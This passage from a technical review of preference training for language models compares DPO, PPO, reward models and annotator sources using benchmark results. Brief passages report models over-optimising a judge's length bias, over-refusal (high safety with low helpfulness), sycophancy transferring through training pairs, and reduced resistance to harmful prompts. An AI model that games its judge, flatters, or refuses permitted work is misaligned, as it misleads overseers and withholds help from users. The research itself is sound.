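| 70B, mixed data | 51.5 | 52.0 | 61.8 | 61.1 |

They think UltraFeedback was already varied enough. A later run on Llama 3 8B did much worse, with the average falling from 65.8 to 58.9 and reasoning from 60.8 to 40.6. They describe this as a similar trend, but a drop this large in one run looks more like unstable training than an ordinary effect of the prompts.

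### What human annotators add

NVIDIA has continued to pay people to annotate its preference data. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset labelled by more than 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions. Annotators needed a relevant degree to judge science questions and work experience as software engineers to judge code. The paper argues that a dataset labelled by GPT-4 can be no better than GPT-4's judgement, and that GPT-4 favours its own answers and those of models trained to imitate it.

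They trained reward models from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on this dataset and three others. JudgeBench tests whether a judge can tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

| Training data | Labels | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3, multilingual part | Human | 82.4 | 69.4 |
| HelpSteer3, English parts | Human | 79.9 | 73.7 |
| HelpSteer3, everything | Human | 78.5 | 68.9 |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | Human | 77.3 | 68.6 |
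| INF-ORM-Preference | Human and model | 76.3 | 66.9 |
| Skywork-Preference | Human and model | 73.6 | 64.9 |

The human datasets give better results, but the best results come from parts of HelpSteer3 that stood out on these same benchmarks. The full HelpSteer3 dataset beats the better mixed dataset by only about 2 points. The datasets also differ in their prompts and responses, and none has only model labels, so the experiment doesn't isolate the value of human judgement.

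Replacing many people with several models removes much of the disagreement in preference labels, although a single model can agree with people about as often as they agree with each other. Karouzos and colleagues compared their GPT-5-nano judge with three annotators on answers to engineering and cooking questions. The judge agreed with the annotators 62–80% of the time, and the annotators agreed with each other 69% and 77% of the time on average. In *TaP*, Jin, Shen and colleagues (2025) found that six model judges agreed with each other 90–96% of the time on 300 pairs of Chinese answers, while three human annotators agreed 77–80% of the time. All three were doctoral students with interests in computer science, so a broader group would probably have disagreed more.

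Developers can also filter disagreement out of human datasets. In HelpSteer2-Preference, raw agreement between annotators was moderate, at 0.49 on a scale where 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.88 after the developers kept only the three most similar judgements for each pair and dropped pairs with wide disagreement or no clear winner. Some of the removed judgements were careless, but others probably reflected genuine differences of opinion.

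Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) measured such differences directly in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. They showed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India everyday prompts, each with four possible answers. Three answers expressed contrasting values or a balance between them. For example, one might comfort someone after a loss in a religious way and another in a secular way. People's choices varied widely within every country. When 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, almost all leaned towards secular values and self-expression, a range that matched only 41% of the participants. The main analysis leaves out cases where people chose the fourth answer, an ordinary one from Llama, so it may overstate how many people would be unhappy with a typical reply.

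This uniformity limits what a model can learn from any judge's choices. If every candidate answer is secular, even a religious annotator can only choose between secular answers. Zhang, Milli and colleagues tested this with prompts from PRISM, a dataset of conversations about values. They had a GPT-4o judge label answers according to one value at a time, then trained two Llama models on the labels with SFT, DPO and GRPO. The trained models beat the originals only about half the time when the answers were sampled in the usual way, even from 21 different models. Win rates rose to around 70–90% when one model wrote four answers together, with an instruction to represent diverse values.

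They used this method to collect Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people. At least ten people compared responses to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can study how people disagree instead of averaging their choices. The training experiments used only the model judge's labels, so they don't show how much training on Community Alignment's human choices would improve an assistant.

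Developers can also combine human and model judges. For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), the project behind Rufus-Air's reward model, model annotators received the human annotators' guidelines and up to eight labelled examples before judging a new pair. This should bring the models' labels closer to the human ones, but the models can only copy preferences that appear in the guidelines and examples.

### How a judge's tastes reach the trained model

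*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that three of four model judges favoured longer responses, while the fourth, a Skywork model, did not. According to the paper, accuracy against human labels can hide such biases, so training with two equally accurate judges may produce quite different assistants.

HelpSteer3 shows that groups of human annotators can have the same effect. One company supplied annotators for the English parts and another for the multilingual part. The English and multilingual reward models both preferred a short correct answer to a short incorrect one about 85% of the time. When the incorrect answer was longer, the figure fell to 60% for the English model but only to 78% for the multilingual one.

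Wang, Zeng and colleagues then trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct against each reward model using RLOO, a simpler relative of PPO. The English reward model raised Llama's Arena-Hard score from 62.4 to 87.0, and the multilingual one raised it to 69.8. The larger gain, as scored by an LLM judge, thus came from the reward model that was more prone to overrate long answers. Preferences shared by that reward model and the judge may partly explain the gap, but the two runs also used different prompts, each taking them from its own reward model's training set.

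Ivison and colleagues give clearer evidence, because they changed only how hard the policy optimised the reward. Their reward models were trained on GPT-4's preferences. As they weakened the KL penalty, scores rose on AlpacaEval 2, which GPT-4 judges, but fell on GSM8K, which tests mathematics. Longer training had a similar effect. AlpacaEval 2 scores kept improving over three passes through the prompts, but scores on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows exact instructions, peaked halfway through the first pass, and GSM8K scores peaked at the end of that pass. A developer who tracked only AlpacaEval 2 would have kept training while the other two scores fell.

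Using a different judge for the final evaluation helps only if its biases differ from those of the judge that labelled the data. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) proposes estimating a judge's biases without human labels by comparing it with a reference built from other model judges. This can reveal a bias toward the judge's own model family, but not a bias that all the judges share.

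## Experiments that change how the two responses in a pair are made

To find out whether a model learns more from copying the chosen response or from the difference between the two responses, researchers keep the prompts, starting model and objective fixed and change the source of the responses. If copying matters more, developers should use the best answers they can get, whereas if the difference matters more, two mediocre answers would do as long as one is clearly better. The developers of SmolLM3 and Olmo 3 relied partly on the second possibility when they paired answers from a large and a small Qwen3 model.

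### Learning from answers worse than the model's own

In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues removed every UltraFeedback response written by a model whose Chatbot Arena rating was near or above that of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They trained two Llama instruct models on the remaining data, using either SFT on the chosen responses or DPO on the pairs. The scores are averages over eight benchmarks.

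| Training | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8 | 63.9 |
| SFT on the chosen responses | 54.0 | 56.1 |
| DPO on the pairs | 59.0 | 64.5 |

SFT made the models imitate worse answers and lowered the 8B model's IFEval score from 78.2 to 59.9, whereas DPO with the same chosen responses raised it to 81.1. The 8B model's average gain of 0.6 points could be noise, but the 8.4-point difference between DPO and SFT is far too large to be noise.

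Geng and colleagues propose the delta learning hypothesis, which they conclude holds: a pair can improve a model even when the chosen response is no better than what the model already writes, provided it is better than the rejected one. In a stricter test, the model being trained, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, wrote the chosen responses and a 3B model from the same family wrote the rejected ones. DPO on these pairs raised the average score by 0.4 points, DPO on the reversed pairs lowered it by 0.7, and SFT on the model's own responses lowered it by 1.2. The changes are small, but their order fits the hypothesis.

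Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models*, found larger gains on mathematics and knowledge tests. They trained Qwen3-8B on pairs of responses from three model families, all weaker than Qwen3-8B, and always used the larger model's response as the chosen one. Qwen3-8B's average score rose from 72.5 to between 73.3 and 77.2, depending on the family. The labels were noisy, as the larger model was right in only about two thirds of the pairs where exactly one final answer was correct. Training on responses from another two models, which had been trained to use a simulated search engine, made Qwen3-8B worse at a search task, so a stronger and a weaker model from the same family do not always produce useful pairs.

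### Three bold headings over two

Bold headings give a simple example of how a model can go beyond its training data. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct averaged 5.9 bold headings per answer before Geng and colleagues trained it on answers with fixed numbers of headings, treating more headings as better.

| Training | Headings per answer afterwards |
|---|---|
| SFT on answers with 9 headings | 24.6 |
| SFT on answers with 3 headings | 4.4 |
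| SFT on answers with 2 headings | 2.9 |
| DPO, 3 headings over 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 headings over 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 headings over 3 | 6.1 |

SFT on responses with three headings lowered the model's number of headings per response towards three. DPO on pairs where the preferred response had three headings and the rejected one had two raised it to 81.1, and the model turned nearly every word into a heading. Learning to add headings in general widens the log-ratio gap in every pair, and DPO's loss doesn't limit the number to three. When both responses in the pair had three headings, the number barely changed, so the difference between the responses caused the rise.

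The experiment also shows the risk of learning from the difference between two responses. Going beyond the chosen response is useful when the two differ in the quality of their reasoning, but it can ruin the answers when they differ in formatting.

### Why two poor teachers can help a better student

Geng and colleagues prove a version of the hypothesis for a simple classifier, which labels a point by which side of a plane it lies on. Each classifier has a direction, and its accuracy depends only on the angle between that direction and the true one. Training the student to prefer the better teacher's labels moves the student's direction along the better teacher's direction minus the worse teacher's. This difference always points partly towards the true direction, even if both teachers are less accurate than the student.

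The rest of the difference comes from the teachers' errors, and it can do harm. Let $\alpha_0$, $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ be the cosines of the angles between the truth and the student, the better teacher and the worse teacher. Let $e_0$, $e_c$ and $e_r$ be the parts of their unit directions that are perpendicular to the truth. Training initially helps if

$$(\alpha_c-\alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2)>\alpha_0\,\langle e_0,\;e_c-e_r\rangle .$$

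The left side is the useful signal. The right side is large when the difference between the teachers' errors resembles the student's errors. In many dimensions, random errors are nearly perpendicular, so the right side is usually close to zero. For a student that is 80% accurate and teachers that are 70% and 60% accurate, at least 90% of randomly drawn teacher pairs help the student when there are more than 2,000 dimensions.

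However, the guaranteed gain can be tiny. If the errors in this example are exactly perpendicular, stopping training at the best moment raises the student's accuracy from 80% to only 80.2%. Training forever would lower it to about 57%, because the student would end up pointing along the difference between the teachers. The theorem therefore explains why the direction can be right, but not why language models gain several points. It also assumes that the errors are random, and two language models often differ systematically, for example in answer length.

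### Matching Tülu 3 with two small models

Geng and colleagues tested the method at full scale by keeping Tülu 3's 8B SFT checkpoint and preference prompts but replacing the responses. One small model wrote every chosen response, and the next smaller model in its family wrote every rejected one. No judge checked the labels. The scores are averages over eleven benchmarks.

| Preference data | Score of the model that wrote the chosen responses | Score after DPO |
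|---|---|---|
| None (SFT checkpoint) | | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Tülu 3's own pairs | | 63.0 |

Training on responses from the best pair of small models worked as well as training on Tülu 3's preference data, even though GPT-4o graded the chosen responses lower on average (3.98 out of 5 for Qwen 2.5 3B's, against 4.44 for Tülu 3's). Generating the responses took about 6% as much computation, and the method saved roughly $10,000 in GPT-4o labelling. It also matched the original preference data when used to train OLMo-2-7B-SFT (55.0 against 54.8).

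Qwen 2.5 3B scores lower than the Tülu checkpoint on average, but higher on seven of the eleven benchmarks, including competition mathematics (63.1 against 31.2). On the four benchmarks where Qwen scores lower, training raised the instruction-following score by 7.3 points and the other three scores by about 2 points or less. Some of the gain may therefore come from the chosen responses.

Qwen 2.5 1.5B is a cleaner test because it beats the checkpoint only on competition mathematics. Training on its answers still raised the average score by 2.1 points, and by more than a point when that benchmark is excluded. This is good evidence that the difference between responses can help by itself, but the effect is much smaller than with the 3B model.

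Using model size as the label seems to have done little harm. GPT-4o agreed with it on 80.5% of the pairs from the 3B and 1.5B models, and training on GPT-4o's labels gave an average of 62.9.

### The argument that the chosen response matters most

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, argue that DPO's results depend mainly on the quality of the chosen response. Their theory treats the chosen and rejected responses to a prompt as independent draws from two distributions, $\pi_c$ and $\pi_r$. The policy that minimises the DPO loss is then

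$$\pi(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_c(y\mid x)}{\pi_r(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

If the rejected responses come from the reference model and beta is 1, this policy equals $\pi_c$, so training can at best copy the chosen responses. Pan and colleagues also prove that when the current policy writes the rejected responses throughout training, DPO with a small beta behaves almost like SFT on the chosen ones. When they tested this on UltraFeedback prompts, the two methods scored 37.6 and 35.8 on AlpacaEval 2.

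In general, though, their formula also allows a model to surpass the chosen responses. Suppose the reference model answers a question well 80% of the time, the model that wrote the chosen responses 60%, and the model that wrote the rejected responses 40%. With beta at 1, the best policy answers well 90% of the time. If the reference model had written the rejected responses instead, the best policy would answer well 60% of the time, the same rate as the chosen responses. The limit applies when the rejected responses are as good as the model's own, so it does not apply to pairs from two weaker models.

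Pan and colleagues started from the same Tülu 3 checkpoint as Geng and colleagues. They used a reward model to rank five responses to each prompt, then varied one response in the pair at a time. Each result is an average over three seeds. "Other four" is the average of GSM8K, MMLU, IFEval and TruthfulQA.

| Chosen / rejected | UltraFeedback: AlpacaEval 2 | UltraFeedback: other four | Open Assistant: AlpacaEval 2 | Open Assistant: other four |
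|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 12.7 | 65.0 | 12.7 | 65.0 |
| Low / worst | 25.8 | 68.3 | 15.2 | 63.1 |
| Medium / worst | 26.7 | 68.6 | 17.0 | 64.5 |
| High / worst | 30.9 | 70.4 | 17.4 | 64.3 |
| Best / worst | 36.5 | 71.2 | 20.9 | 65.5 |
| Best / low | 34.5 | 69.9 | 19.2 | 65.3 |
| Best / medium | 34.2 | 69.9 | 19.3 | 65.7 |
| Best / high | 33.6 | 69.1 | 19.6 | 65.2 |

On AlpacaEval 2, improving the chosen response clearly matters more than worsening the rejected one. With UltraFeedback prompts, improving the chosen response from low to best quality added 10.7 points, while worsening the rejected response from high to worst quality added 2.9. On the other four benchmarks, the two gains were much closer, at 2.9 and about 2 points. With UltraFeedback prompts, most scores rise as the rejected response gets worse, although Pan and colleagues see no steady trend when only that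 response changes. With the much smaller Open Assistant dataset, changing the rejected response made little difference.

Improving the chosen response while keeping the rejected one fixed also widens the quality gap between them, so these comparisons overstate the effect of chosen quality. Pan and colleagues therefore built datasets that vary chosen quality and the gap separately. Raising the chosen response's reward-model score by 2 to 3 points while keeping the gap similar added 7.1 to 8.7 points on AlpacaEval 2. Widening the gap with identical chosen responses added only 0.8 to 1.4 points, about as much as averages of three runs could differ by chance.

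### Whether a quality threshold reconciles the results

Geng and colleagues made 21 datasets, one for each possible pairing of seven Qwen 2.5 models from 0.5B to 72B, and had GPT-4o grade samples of each model's answers from 1 to 5. Results after DPO improved as the gap between the two models' average grades grew to about 0.55, then levelled off. When they compared the best dataset for each model that wrote chosen responses, they found that better chosen responses helped until they were about as good as those of the model being trained, and added little after that.

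This threshold explains part of what Pan and colleagues found. In the Open Assistant runs, low-quality chosen responses left the model worse on the other four benchmarks than before training, as expected if those responses fell below the threshold. With UltraFeedback prompts, improving the chosen response from high to best added only 0.8 points on the other four benchmarks, which is consistent with gains levelling off. But it added 5.6 points on AlpacaEval 2, which the threshold does not explain. Locating the threshold in these data would require scoring the student's own answers with the same reward model.

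The gap may also have had a small effect because it was already large in all of these datasets. The smallest average gap in the datasets that separate the two factors is 1.34, which under the Bradley-Terry model means a 79% chance that a judge prefers the chosen response. Widening the gap beyond that may add little. The two studies measured gaps on different scales, so this explanation is plausible but unproven.

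In the Qwen experiments, high-quality chosen answers did not guarantee that DPO would improve the student. DPO made the student worse than the SFT checkpoint when the chosen answers came from the 72B model and the rejected answers came from the 32B or 14B model. The likelihoods of both responses fell during training. Geng and colleagues suspect that the student was learning to avoid rejected answers that were much better than its own.

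Results on reasoning tasks are similar. Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing the Delta*, trained an 8B Nemotron model on mathematics. SFT on answers from a weak 7B model hurt it, while SFT on answers from DeepSeek-R1 helped. Yet DPO worked about equally well whether the pairs preferred the 7B model's answers to a 3B model's or DeepSeek-R1's correct answers to its incorrect ones. When they kept the 3B model's answers as rejected and used stronger models for the chosen ones, mathematics scores barely changed but science and coding scores rose. Stronger chosen answers also widened the gap between chosen and rejected answers, so this trend cannot show whether the better answers or the wider gap was responsible.

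Lee and colleagues paired answers from the same 4B model and tried all four combinations of correct and incorrect for the chosen and rejected answers. Each combination raised the mathematics score, from 71.1% to between 71.9% and 73.0%, even when an incorrect answer was chosen over a correct one. Some of the gain may therefore not depend on which answer is labelled as chosen. Training on randomly labelled pairs would test this.

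They also found that the 5,000 pairs with the largest gaps in reasoning quality worked about as well as all 16,500. This does not necessarily conflict with *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025), which recommends pairs with small gaps, because that paper measures the gap in the policy's implicit reward. The reward gap is small when the policy does not yet favour the chosen response, which can happen even when the quality gap is large.

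### How length and style are learned along with quality

DPO's only training signal is which response won, so the model can learn any property that differs between chosen and rejected responses. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) analyses this with a policy that scores a response by a weighted sum of features. Some features, such as correctness, determine the preference, while others, such as formatting, only correlate with it in the training data.

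DPO treats all pairs equally at the start of training, so the first gradient step changes each feature's weight in proportion to the average difference in that feature between chosen and rejected responses. If chosen responses exceed rejected ones by an average of 0.2 in correctness and 0.8 in length, on comparable scales, the first step raises the weight on length four times as much as the weight on correctness.

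Removing the average difference does not fully solve the problem. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) explains that the model can also learn to favour a style because it correlates with content, for instance if the more accurate answer in each pair also tends to be longer. Adding ties, which are pairs that give the same facts in different styles, partly helps. Since neither response should win, the model has less reason to favour a style.

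Larger models differ from smaller ones in more than quality, and developers may not want a model to learn all of these differences. Olmo 3's developers limited the difference in length for some of their pairs, and Blank, Ying and colleagues found that such pairs can also pass on sycophancy (*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, 2026). But in Geng and colleagues' best dataset, the chosen responses were slightly shorter than the rejected ones, at 709 tokens against 776, so its success did not depend on teaching the model to write more.

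The same dataset made the student easier to manipulate into harmful answers, lowering its average score for resisting such prompts from 90.1 to 74.7. Geng and colleagues point out that Qwen 2.5 3B scores lower than the 1.5B model (57.6 against 71.1), so the pairs may have taught the student to resist less. This can't be the whole explanation, because the student's score also fell to 82.0 with the Llama pair, where the larger model scores higher, and to 79.1 with Tülu 3's own data. The prompts these datasets share may be partly responsible.

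### When all pairs come from two models

Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, argue that a dataset with only two writers makes such shortcuts especially easy. Suppose the model behind the chosen responses uses a feature, such as bullet points, in a share $p_c$ of its answers, and the other model uses it in a share $p_r$. If they write independently, a classifier that looks only at this feature can pick out the chosen response with accuracy

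$$\frac{1}{2}+\frac{1}{2}\,|p_c-p_r| .$$

If the same two models write every pair and one of them wrote the chosen response in 70% of pairs, a rule that always picks that model's response is 70% accurate. Collecting more pairs from the same two models doesn't reduce this accuracy. An average over the whole dataset can hide the stylistic difference between them, if one uses more bullet points in mathematics and the other uses more in coding. When many models write the responses, one that favours bullet points will sometimes write the chosen response and sometimes the rejected one, so bullet points are less useful for predicting which response is better. They remain informative if better models generally use more of them.

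Curci and colleagues took the prompts from OLMo 2's 1B preference dataset, which has responses from many models and labels from a judge model, and replaced the responses with ones from a single pair of models. They trained on each version for 1,000 steps with length-normalised DPO. The table shows the change in average score across seven benchmarks for the four models trained under every condition.

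| Model trained | Original data, judge's labels | Single pair, average of five pairs | Seven models pooled, labelled by size | Nine models, labelled by benchmark scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | +3.18 | +0.55 | +0.79 | +1.45 |
| Gemma 2 2B | +3.83 | +0.82 | +1.21 | +2.00 |
| Qwen1.5 4B | +2.64 | +0.15 | +0.11 | +0.54 |
| Mistral 7B | +0.52 | +0.14 | +0.49 | +0.06 |

The original data did better than the average single pair every time, though the gap for Mistral is small enough to be noise. One Qwen3 pair also did worse than the original data on two more models, Qwen1.5 7B and Aya 23 8B. OLMo-2-1B-SFT, the model the dataset was designed for, gained 4.8 points on four benchmarks with the original data and lost 0.1 with the average single pair, so the result did not depend on the prompts being poorly suited to the other models.

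The shortcuts do exist. In the two Qwen3 pairs, the chosen response was longer about 82% of the time, compared with 55% in the original data. In the pairs from OLMo 2 models, length barely distinguished chosen responses from rejected ones, but formatting did. For one of these pairs, a classifier given only features such as bold text and answer markers ranked a chosen response to a mathematics problem above a rejected one 83% of the time. For another pair, included as an extreme case, the classifier was right every time.

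It is less certain that these shortcuts caused the poor results. During training, the policy's implicit reward was higher for the chosen response than for the rejected one about 27% more often with single pairs than with the original data, but benchmark scores improved less. Curci and colleagues interpret this as the policy learning the shortcut instead of quality. But the responses changed along with the number of writers, and a consistent quality gap between a large and a small model would also make pairs easier to rank. Length bias also doesn't predict the results well. The Gemma pair had the largest length difference, yet it did better on average across the four models in the table than either Qwen3 pair.

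Evidence is also mixed on whether it helps to use more models to write the responses. Pooling responses from seven models, still labelled by model size, changed the results by less than half a point compared with single pairs of models. Gains were larger with nine models, which the researchers ranked by mathematics, coding and IFEval scores instead of size, and IFEval improved most. The new ranking may have helped as much as the variety of models. When Sun and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on pairs from all three model families together, it scored 74.9, about the same as the average of the three separate runs and well below the best one. It scored 79.3 when they trained on each family separately and merged the resulting weight changes.

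These findings limit where Geng and colleagues' method is likely to work, but don't overturn their finding that it matched Tülu 3. Curci and colleagues trained models that were mostly smaller or older than Tülu 3's checkpoint, and did not test the pairing of Qwen 2.5 3B and 1.5B. In at least one of their pairs, Gemma 2 27B over 9B, the rejected answers came from a model much stronger than the ones they trained, and Geng and colleagues had seen DPO do harm in that situation. Single-pair training was also sensitive to its settings. Learning rates that suited the original data often damaged the model, so Curci and colleagues had to try lower ones to make the comparison fair.

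## Experiments that compare fixed pairs with fresh responses

DPO normally trains on response pairs fixed before training begins. As the model changes, those responses become less like what it would write. PPO-style training samples new responses throughout, and in many comparisons, its higher scores are attributed to this. But PPO also uses a separate reward model and a different loss, so a direct comparison of PPO and DPO changes three things at once.

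Iterative DPO and online DPO help to separate them, because they keep DPO's loss but replace the responses. In iterative DPO, the developer first trains a reward model on the recorded pairs. The current policy then writes several answers to each prompt in a batch, the reward model picks the best and the worst, and DPO trains on these new pairs. The cycle repeats, often about three times, usually with new prompts. Online DPO generates and ranks new answers at every training step. With the dough prompt, the policy might learn from early pairs to stay under 80 words. Once all its answers do so, it can learn from new pairs to explain yeast better, while a fixed pair would still be about the word limit.

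| Training | Separate reward model | Responses | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | No | Fixed | DPO |
| Offline DPO with a reward model's labels | Yes | Fixed | DPO |
| Iterative DPO | Yes | New in each round | DPO |
| Online DPO | Yes | New at each step | DPO |
| PPO, GRPO | Yes | New at each step or every few steps | Reinforcement learning |

### PPO and DPO on five datasets

Ivison and colleagues trained their 13B Tülu 2 model with both DPO and PPO on five preference datasets. For PPO, they trained a 13B reward model on the same pairs that DPO used and took the prompts from the same dataset. They cut the larger datasets to 60,908 pairs. The last four columns show PPO's score minus DPO's.

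| Preference data | DPO average | PPO average | Coding | Safety | Reasoning | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 | +4.0 | +0.6 | 0.0 | −2.0 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | 54.7 | 55.9 | +0.5 | +12.1 | −1.0 | −2.7 |
| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 | +1.7 | −0.6 | +1.0 | −2.0 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 | +6.6 | −0.7 | +5.4 | −8.0 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 | +1.8 | −0.1 | +1.1 | +2.2 |
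| Mean difference | | +0.7 | +2.9 | +2.3 | +1.3 | −2.5 |

PPO had a higher average than DPO on every dataset, and the mean difference of 0.7 points was statistically significant (p < 0.05). The choice of dataset changed DPO's average by up to 6.3 points.

The category averages depend heavily on single datasets. All of PPO's advantage in safety comes from the Chatbot Arena votes, and on the other four datasets PPO was 0.2 points worse on average. Nectar accounts for most of PPO's gain in reasoning and most of its loss in truthfulness. In coding, more than half of PPO's lead comes from DPO lowering the SFT model's score. The SFT model scored 45.1, the five DPO models averaged 43.5, and the PPO models averaged 46.4.

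PPO also led by 3.4 points on AlpacaEval 2, but by only 0.1 points in the instruction-following category, which also includes the original AlpacaEval and IFEval. PPO tended to win on the original AlpacaEval too, so it must have done worse on IFEval. PPO-trained models were also far more likely to write out their reasoning on mathematics problems, which may explain some of the gain in reasoning.

Both methods used the same number of labelled pairs, but PPO also used responses that the policy generated during training. The experiment therefore compares PPO as a whole with DPO, and can't show whether the extra responses, the reward model or the loss produced the 0.7-point difference.

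### A larger reward model

If PPO's benefit came mainly from a good reward model, a better one should widen PPO's lead. Ivison and colleagues replaced the 13B reward model with a 70B one trained on the same UltraFeedback pairs. Best-of-16 sampling with the 70B reward model raised the SFT model's score by 10.3 points, compared with 5.8 with the 13B one.

Little of that improvement carried over to the policy. After PPO, the GSM8K score rose from 53 to 58, but the overall average rose only from 62.2 to 62.8, and GSM8K alone accounts for about 0.4 points of that gain. Adding more preference datasets to the 13B reward model's training raised its RewardBench score from 61.0 to 79.8, but the policy's average fell to 61.6.

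A repeat on Llama 3 8B gave similar results. DPO averaged 64.1, PPO with an 8B reward model 64.9, and PPO with a 70B reward model 65.8. (One sentence in the paper has DPO ahead in this repeat, but the scores show the opposite.)

### How three studies in 2024 explained the online advantage

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) blamed DPO's shortcomings on the mismatch between the recorded responses and the ones the model writes in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* They proved that every policy PPO can reach also minimises the DPO loss, but that DPO can also reach policies that put probability on responses missing from the data. To test the effect of the mismatch, they trained Llama 2 7B on SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for safety and helpfulness. They scored the results with the dataset's own evaluation models and measured helpfulness relative to the model released by the dataset's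 developers.

| Training | Safe responses | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on general instructions | 41.6% | −2.62 |
| The same, then DPO | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| SFT on the dataset's safe responses as well, then DPO | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| Iterative DPO, round 1 | 86.7% | −3.22 |
| Iterative DPO, round 4 | 99.9% | −2.96 |
| SFT on general instructions, then PPO | 99.5% | +1.69 |
| SFT on the dataset's safe responses as well, then PPO | 99.6% | +4.47 |

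Moving the starting model closer to the data helped DPO, and fresh responses helped it more. But iterative DPO, which uses fresh responses, matched PPO only on safety. High safety with low helpfulness could mean that the model refused too often.

The gap was smaller in ordinary dialogue. On HH-RLHF, a reward model not used in training scored DPO at 0.611, iterative DPO at 0.678 and PPO at 0.718, so new responses closed about two thirds of the gap between DPO and PPO without changing the loss. GPT-4 preferred PPO's answers to iterative DPO's in 36% of comparisons and iterative DPO's in 28%, with the rest tied.

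Programming experiments gave the opposite result. Xu and colleagues used test cases to decide which programs were correct, which ruled out reward model error. On the easiest problems in one benchmark, PPO raised a 34B model's success rate from 38.6% to 44.4%, while iterative DPO lowered it to 34.2%. The comparison is imperfect because when the model failed to solve a problem, the chosen response was a solution from the dataset, so many pairs contained only one fresh response.

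PPO's success also depended on its settings. With a batch size of 64 and without normalising the advantages, PPO cut the same score to 18.0%. Normalising the advantages, using larger batches and slowly updating the reference model restored the score and then improved it. In dialogue, these changes raised the reward only from 0.706 to 0.718, so tuning PPO seems to matter less for chat than for code.

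Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, tested when fresh responses help. They varied how many responses the policy wrote before training on them. When the batch is large, later updates use responses from an outdated policy. In one task, the true reward was highest for the shortest answers, which the starting model rarely wrote, and fresher responses led to faster learning and higher reward. In another, the best length was the dataset's average of 203 tokens. The starting model already wrote many answers of about that length, and freshness made almost no difference.

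Their explanation is that sampling lets the policy move in steps towards good responses that were initially unlikely. Recorded pairs may contain few of the responses along the way. If so, fresh data should help most when training has to change the model's behaviour substantially, and least when it only refines what the model already does. The pattern held for PPO and two simpler methods, which suggests that it doesn't depend on one loss. PPO also worked about as well with eight updates on each batch of responses as with one, so the responses need not be perfectly fresh. Fresh responses also did better in a small test with a 1.4-billion-parameter chat model, but most of the evidence comes from artificial rewards based on length.

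*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) most cleanly separates the effect of sampling from that of the loss. It used IPO to train 770-million-parameter T5 models both offline and online. An 11-billion-parameter model labelled the recorded pairs in place of human judges. The offline policies learned directly from these pairs. The online policies generated new responses, which a smaller preference model trained on the same pairs then compared. Online training reached a higher peak win rate on all four datasets and generally did better at the same KL divergence from the starting model. The online runs used a single configuration, while the offline runs included a search over settings.

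Next, they saved every labelled pair from an online run, shuffled the pairs and trained a new model on them. The responses, labels and loss were the same as in the online run, but the pairs no longer matched what the policy was writing at the time. On Chatbot Arena data, the shuffled run came much closer to online training. On the other datasets, it did little better than the ordinary offline runs. The shuffled run also used the separate preference model's labels, so that model can't account for the whole gap. A small amount of shuffling did no harm, which fits the finding by Tajwar and colleagues that slightly outdated responses are good enough.

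Tang and colleagues found that pairs of better responses, written by the strong final online policy, barely improved an offline model either. Offline training worked better when at least one response in each pair came from the model as it was before that training. Offline policies also became better at telling preferred responses from rejected ones in the recorded pairs, but this accuracy had little relation to how well they wrote. Their explanation is that an offline model can rank the pairs correctly while making both responses improbable, whereas online training shifts probability among responses the model is likely to produce.

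The conclusion is somewhat weaker for larger models. As policies grew to 11 billion parameters, the shuffled runs moved closer to the online ones on two of three tasks. The gap between ordinary offline and online training also shrank, but more slowly.

### How much a separate reward model explains

In *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) argue that earlier work overlooked the reward model. They trained a 2.8B Pythia model on HH-RLHF prompts and used a 7B reward model to simulate the judge. They also trained a separate reward model, starting from the same checkpoint as the policy and using the same pairs. It predicted the judge's preferences better than DPO's implicit reward did.

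To use this advantage without new responses, they kept the recorded pairs and mixed the original labels with the reward model's probabilities. A close comparison could then count as 60% to 40% instead of a clear win. The average win rate covers comparisons with the starting model's answers and with the dataset's chosen responses.

| Training | Average win rate | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 63.3% | 0.92 |
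| Offline DPO with the reward model's probabilities | 68.0% | 1.55 |
| Iterative DPO, after round 2 | 61.8% | |
| Iterative DPO, after round 3 | 72.7% | 2.67 |

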